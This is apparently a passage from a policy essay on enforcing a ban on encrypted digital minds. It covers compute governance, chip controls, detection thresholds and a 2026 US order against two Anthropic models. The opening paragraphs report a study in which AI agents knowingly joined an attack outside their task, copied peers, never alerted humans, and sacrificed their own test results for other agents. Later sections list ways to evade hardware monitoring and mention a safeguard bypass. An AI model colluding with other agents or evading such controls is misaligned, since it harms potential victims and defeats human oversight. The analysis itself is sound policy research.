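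But such refusals were rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. At Grimes's rates, 1,200 humans would also be expected to stay silent for a few days, so the lack of a leak isn't surprising in itself. The small number of agents that considered reporting is more worrying, because it might not have risen in a longer plot.

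Developers could improve on this by training minds to report serious crimes and giving them someone to contact. Encryption could even help, because Christiano's design lets a mind hold conversations that its host can't read. But an owner could still silence it by blocking every outgoing message.

Threats might also deter some minds. An emulated human who expected to be paused for years, or deleted, would probably hesitate to help with a weapon. Copies of an artificial mind might care less. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents knowingly ruined their own chances of passing the test to get information for the others, and one agreed to an experiment after a coordinator had asked it to accept "permadeath". Punishing one copy may not deter a mind that expects the other copies to finish the work.

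If a mind refuses to help, its owner also has options that the leader of a human group lacks. A chemist who refuses can walk out and call the police, but an owner who controls the machine may be able to rerun the mind from an earlier snapshot, with a different story each time, until a copy agrees, unless the mind has Christiano's device for counting inputs. Refusal and reporting offer no protection if the mind itself wants the weapon, because it then has no owner to refuse and no reason to report.

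## Whether a ban on encrypted minds could be enforced

Criminals could have avoided even a compulsory key escrow scheme by using other encryption software, which is free to copy and runs on almost any computer. If they could obtain and run an encrypted mind as easily, a ban would mostly affect people who posed no danger.

Security advocates can reply that a capable mind needs far more hardware than a message does, and that governments can find hardware. Of the technologies Vermeer compared, only encryption had no physical assets to control. Privacy advocates can answer that minds will need less hardware over time and that another country may supply it. Both sides could be right, since a control may work for a few years and then fail.

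### Chips are harder to copy than programs

The argument from hardware comes from research on how to regulate AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the three technical inputs to an AI system, which are data, algorithms and compute. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it. They give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Compute is easier to control, for four reasons:

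- Large-scale AI is detectable, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the class above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Inspectors can quantify it by counting the chips and measuring their speed.
- A few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

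Sastry and colleagues also say that privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far governments may control human talent. But a digital mind is both talent and a computation, so their reason for limiting control of talent conflicts with their case for controlling compute, at least if the mind is a person. This conflict is inferred from their arguments, which were about trained models.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for inspectors to check that nobody has trained a forbidden model:

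1. Each specialised chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, and inspectors check that repeating it would produce those snapshots.
3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The inspectors need to check only a random sample of the chips. If 2% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if those chips were running a mind under homomorphic encryption, the snapshots would be unreadable. The inspectors would learn that the company was computing something in secret, but not what.

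Both works are mainly about training, and both concede that a finished model is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy can run on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to detect. Shavit adds that people can copy the weights without anyone noticing and run them on consumer graphics cards. To prevent this, governments would have to police citizens' personal computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable. This is a serious problem for a ban on encrypted minds, because the ban would mostly concern minds that already exist, and an emulated human wouldn't need a training run.

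Encrypted minds run more slowly and need extra hardware, which makes them easier for enforcers to notice. But an offender who owns a computer doesn't need to hide the mind from a host, and could run it unencrypted in a locked room. A ban on encryption wouldn't affect that offender, although police who found the room could seize the machine and read the mind. The ban would remove the only protection that innocent digital people who rent their hardware have from the host. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it closely resembles the old complaint that escrow burdened the wrong people.

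### Detecting a computation without reading it

A large computer uses electricity and gives off heat whatever it is computing. Encryption can hide what a computation is for, but it doesn't hide that a large computation is running.

Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips, because they bill for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that automatic classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI from a climate simulation. The classifiers were tested in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tried them on customers who disguise their work.

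An encrypted mind would probably be harder to recognise than ordinary AI. Homomorphic encryption replaces each simple operation with many others, so the mind's activity might not resemble anything a classifier had been trained on. From outside, it might look identical to a bank's account processing under the same encryption. An overseer would therefore have to license all large encrypted computations, without knowing which were minds.

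A licence could require owners to identify themselves, limit how much hardware they use, and let the host pause the program if a court orders it. None of this would require anyone to read the encrypted program. The rule is a reconstruction, since no one seems to have proposed exactly this for digital minds, but it fits the argument that the danger comes from scale and speed.

Suppose each owner may use enough hardware to run 1,000 unencrypted minds at human speed (the numbers here are invented). If encryption makes minds run 100 times slower, the owner can hide ten person-years of work a year. If better encryption makes them only 2 times slower, the same limit allows 500 person-years. The overseer would have to keep lowering the limit as encryption improved, and each reduction would restrict more harmless users.

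Owners could also divide the work so that each part stayed below the limit, as some bank customers split large deposits to avoid reporting rules. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 smaller runs. A group of 10,000 copies would be even easier to split up, because each copy is already a separate mind. An owner could rent machines for them using a hundred different names, and the copies could exchange encrypted messages. To catch this, cloud companies would have to check who really controls each account and share their records with one another.

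Governments have taken some steps in this direction. A US executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to verify foreign customers and for developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model. Ansari points out that these rules rely on the figures companies report, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

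### Twenty ways to control the hardware

Cloud records don't cover machines that people own. For those, an overseer would need inspections, controls on the trade in chips, or controls inside the chips. Ansari reviewed the published proposals and sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The table gives some examples and the main ways to defeat them.

| Readiness | Examples | How someone could get round them |
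|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls on chips | Use private machines or a foreign cloud, divide the work, or buy chips through a third country |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that checks a chip's location | Spread the work across providers, or use older chips that nobody registered |
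| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, proofs of how someone trained a model, chips that stop without a valid licence | Tamper with the chip, exploit a flaw in its design, or corrupt it at the factory |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments approve | Unknown, because nobody has built a prototype |

Location checks are among the more promising methods. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key or finding another way to reply on the chip's behalf. Ansari cites an estimate that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years.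 The system would show which country a chip was in, but not what the chip was doing.

Controls inside the chip are more powerful but less developed. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits each block an essential function unless they regularly receive a signed licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, but nobody has produced a working version. In another design, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. A digital person running on that chip would need more than three months to do a day's thinking.

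Whoever controlled the licences could stop minds everywhere. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers might take over such a mechanism and that governments might abuse it. So the objection to key escrow applies here too, though less strongly, because someone who stole the licensing key could halt minds but not read or copy them.

Ansari doesn't think the chips have to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialist laboratory could open and alter a few, but it couldn't afford to alter thousands. Tampering would only have to cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and leave evidence for inspectors to find if a state did it. That standard seems reasonable for training a leading AI model, which takes thousands of chips. It may be too weak for a hidden mind that runs on ten, because the owner would have to alter only those ten.

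The mechanisms also fit encrypted minds poorly because they were designed mostly with training in mind. Ansari finds almost no research on governing models while they run. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Still, anyone trying to enforce a ban now would have to rely mainly on cloud companies, export controls and inspectors.

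### How long a threshold lasts

Even if governments managed to monitor every computer above a certain size, the monitoring would work only until a dangerous mind could run on a smaller one.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is roughly a threefold fall each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold.

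The compute needed could fall faster for an encrypted mind, because encryption methods may improve too. If better algorithms cut the compute threefold each year and the slowdown from encryption halved each year, the total would fall sixfold a year.

If a mind needs M times as much compute as the threshold allows, and its needs fall by a factor of r each year, then

years until the mind fits under the threshold = ln(M) / ln(r)

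For example, suppose the mind needs 100 times the threshold today and r is 3. It will need 33 times the threshold after one year, 11 times after two, 3.7 times after three and 1.2 times after four. It will fit under the threshold early in the fifth year.

| Compute the mind needs today | Years if the need falls threefold a year | Years if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 | 1.3 |
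| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 | 5.1 |

Even a very large margin disappears within a decade. Making the threshold ten times stricter gains only about two years at the slower rate. The table also shows that the slowdown from encryption helps enforcers. If an unencrypted mind would need 10 times the threshold, and encryption multiplies this by 100, the threshold lasts 6.3 years instead of 2.1.

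These periods are rough because the estimates come from training, whereas the threshold would apply to minds already running, and because nobody knows how long such rapid progress can continue. An overseer could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would eventually cover the personal computers that Shavit wanted to leave alone.

A weaker control might still be useful after that. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper every year, from the best ability available at the time, which has required more and more compute. Governments may be able to keep track of the few organisations with the best systems long after they have lost track of older ones. How much this helps probably depends on the weapon. A cyberattack relies on flaws that the defenders missed, so an old mind becomes less dangerous as the defenders get better ones. But a mind that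 could design a pathogen able to kill a million people today might be just as dangerous in ten years, unless vaccines and air filters had improved. This application of the distinction to weapons is a reconstruction.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can then recall, also shorten the time a control stays useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they trail closed models by about four months. If that gap holds, a rule that affects only the companies with the best closed models delays everyone else by about four months. That estimate is an average, so it doesn't show how far behind open models are at weapon design, and the largest of them still need expensive machines.

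Large data centres may also become unnecessary. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet lines. In one project, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A hidden group of minds might spread out in the same way, since each copy could work alone for a while and then report to the others. But a single, very fast mind would probably still need its chips close together, because its parts would have to communicate constantly.

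Ansari worries that the strongest controls will arrive too late. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so even if work had begun in April 2026, they wouldn't be common before late 2031, and perhaps not until 2034. They also depend on a few friendly countries making nearly all advanced chips, an advantage that Ansari thinks could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, yet they too list the viability of controlling compute as an open question.

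### Minds hosted abroad

A ban in one country might move encrypted minds to another. Their owners could rent hardware abroad, and a small state might welcome the business, as some have welcomed secretive banking.

The concentrated chip supply chain gives enforcers some influence, because a country that hosts forbidden minds needs chips and the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell it any. The US already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari reports that, according to one assessment, these controls were mostly successful despite some smuggling through third countries, but that China has made significant progress with its own chips. Threatening to withhold chips would work better against a small haven than against a major power that wanted encrypted minds for itself.

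Governments would also object to remote checks on chips, since few would accept a foreign power being able to switch off their computers. International nuclear inspectors have no such ability and work with the consent of the states they inspect.

### The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models

The US government briefly cut off foreigners' access to an AI system in 2026. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

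According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to them. Its other models stayed available.

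Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions other suspected reasons, including Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

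On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

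A sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, compares the order with the 1990s controls on encryption. Federal investigators looked into whether the release of the encryption program PGP in the early 1990s had broken export law, but people abroad already had the program and could keep using it. Anthropic's customers had no copy of Fable 5. They sent requests to machines the company controlled or rented, so it could end their access in an evening.

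The order therefore supports the claim that a government can enforce a rule against a mind in a known data centre. But the company obeyed it and knew exactly which programs to stop, whereas the host of an encrypted mind would not know which to stop. The host could close the owner's account if the government named the owner. But if the government knew only that some mind on the host's machines was designing a weapon, the host might have to pause all of them, as Anthropic had to cut off Americans along with foreigners.

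Froman expects the order to make other countries reconsider their reliance on American AI. They can build on models that Washington might withdraw at any time, or they can use somewhat less capable domestic and open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Foreign hosts of digital minds would face the same choice if the US required its cloud companies to accept only readable minds. American technology companies made a similar argument against key escrow.
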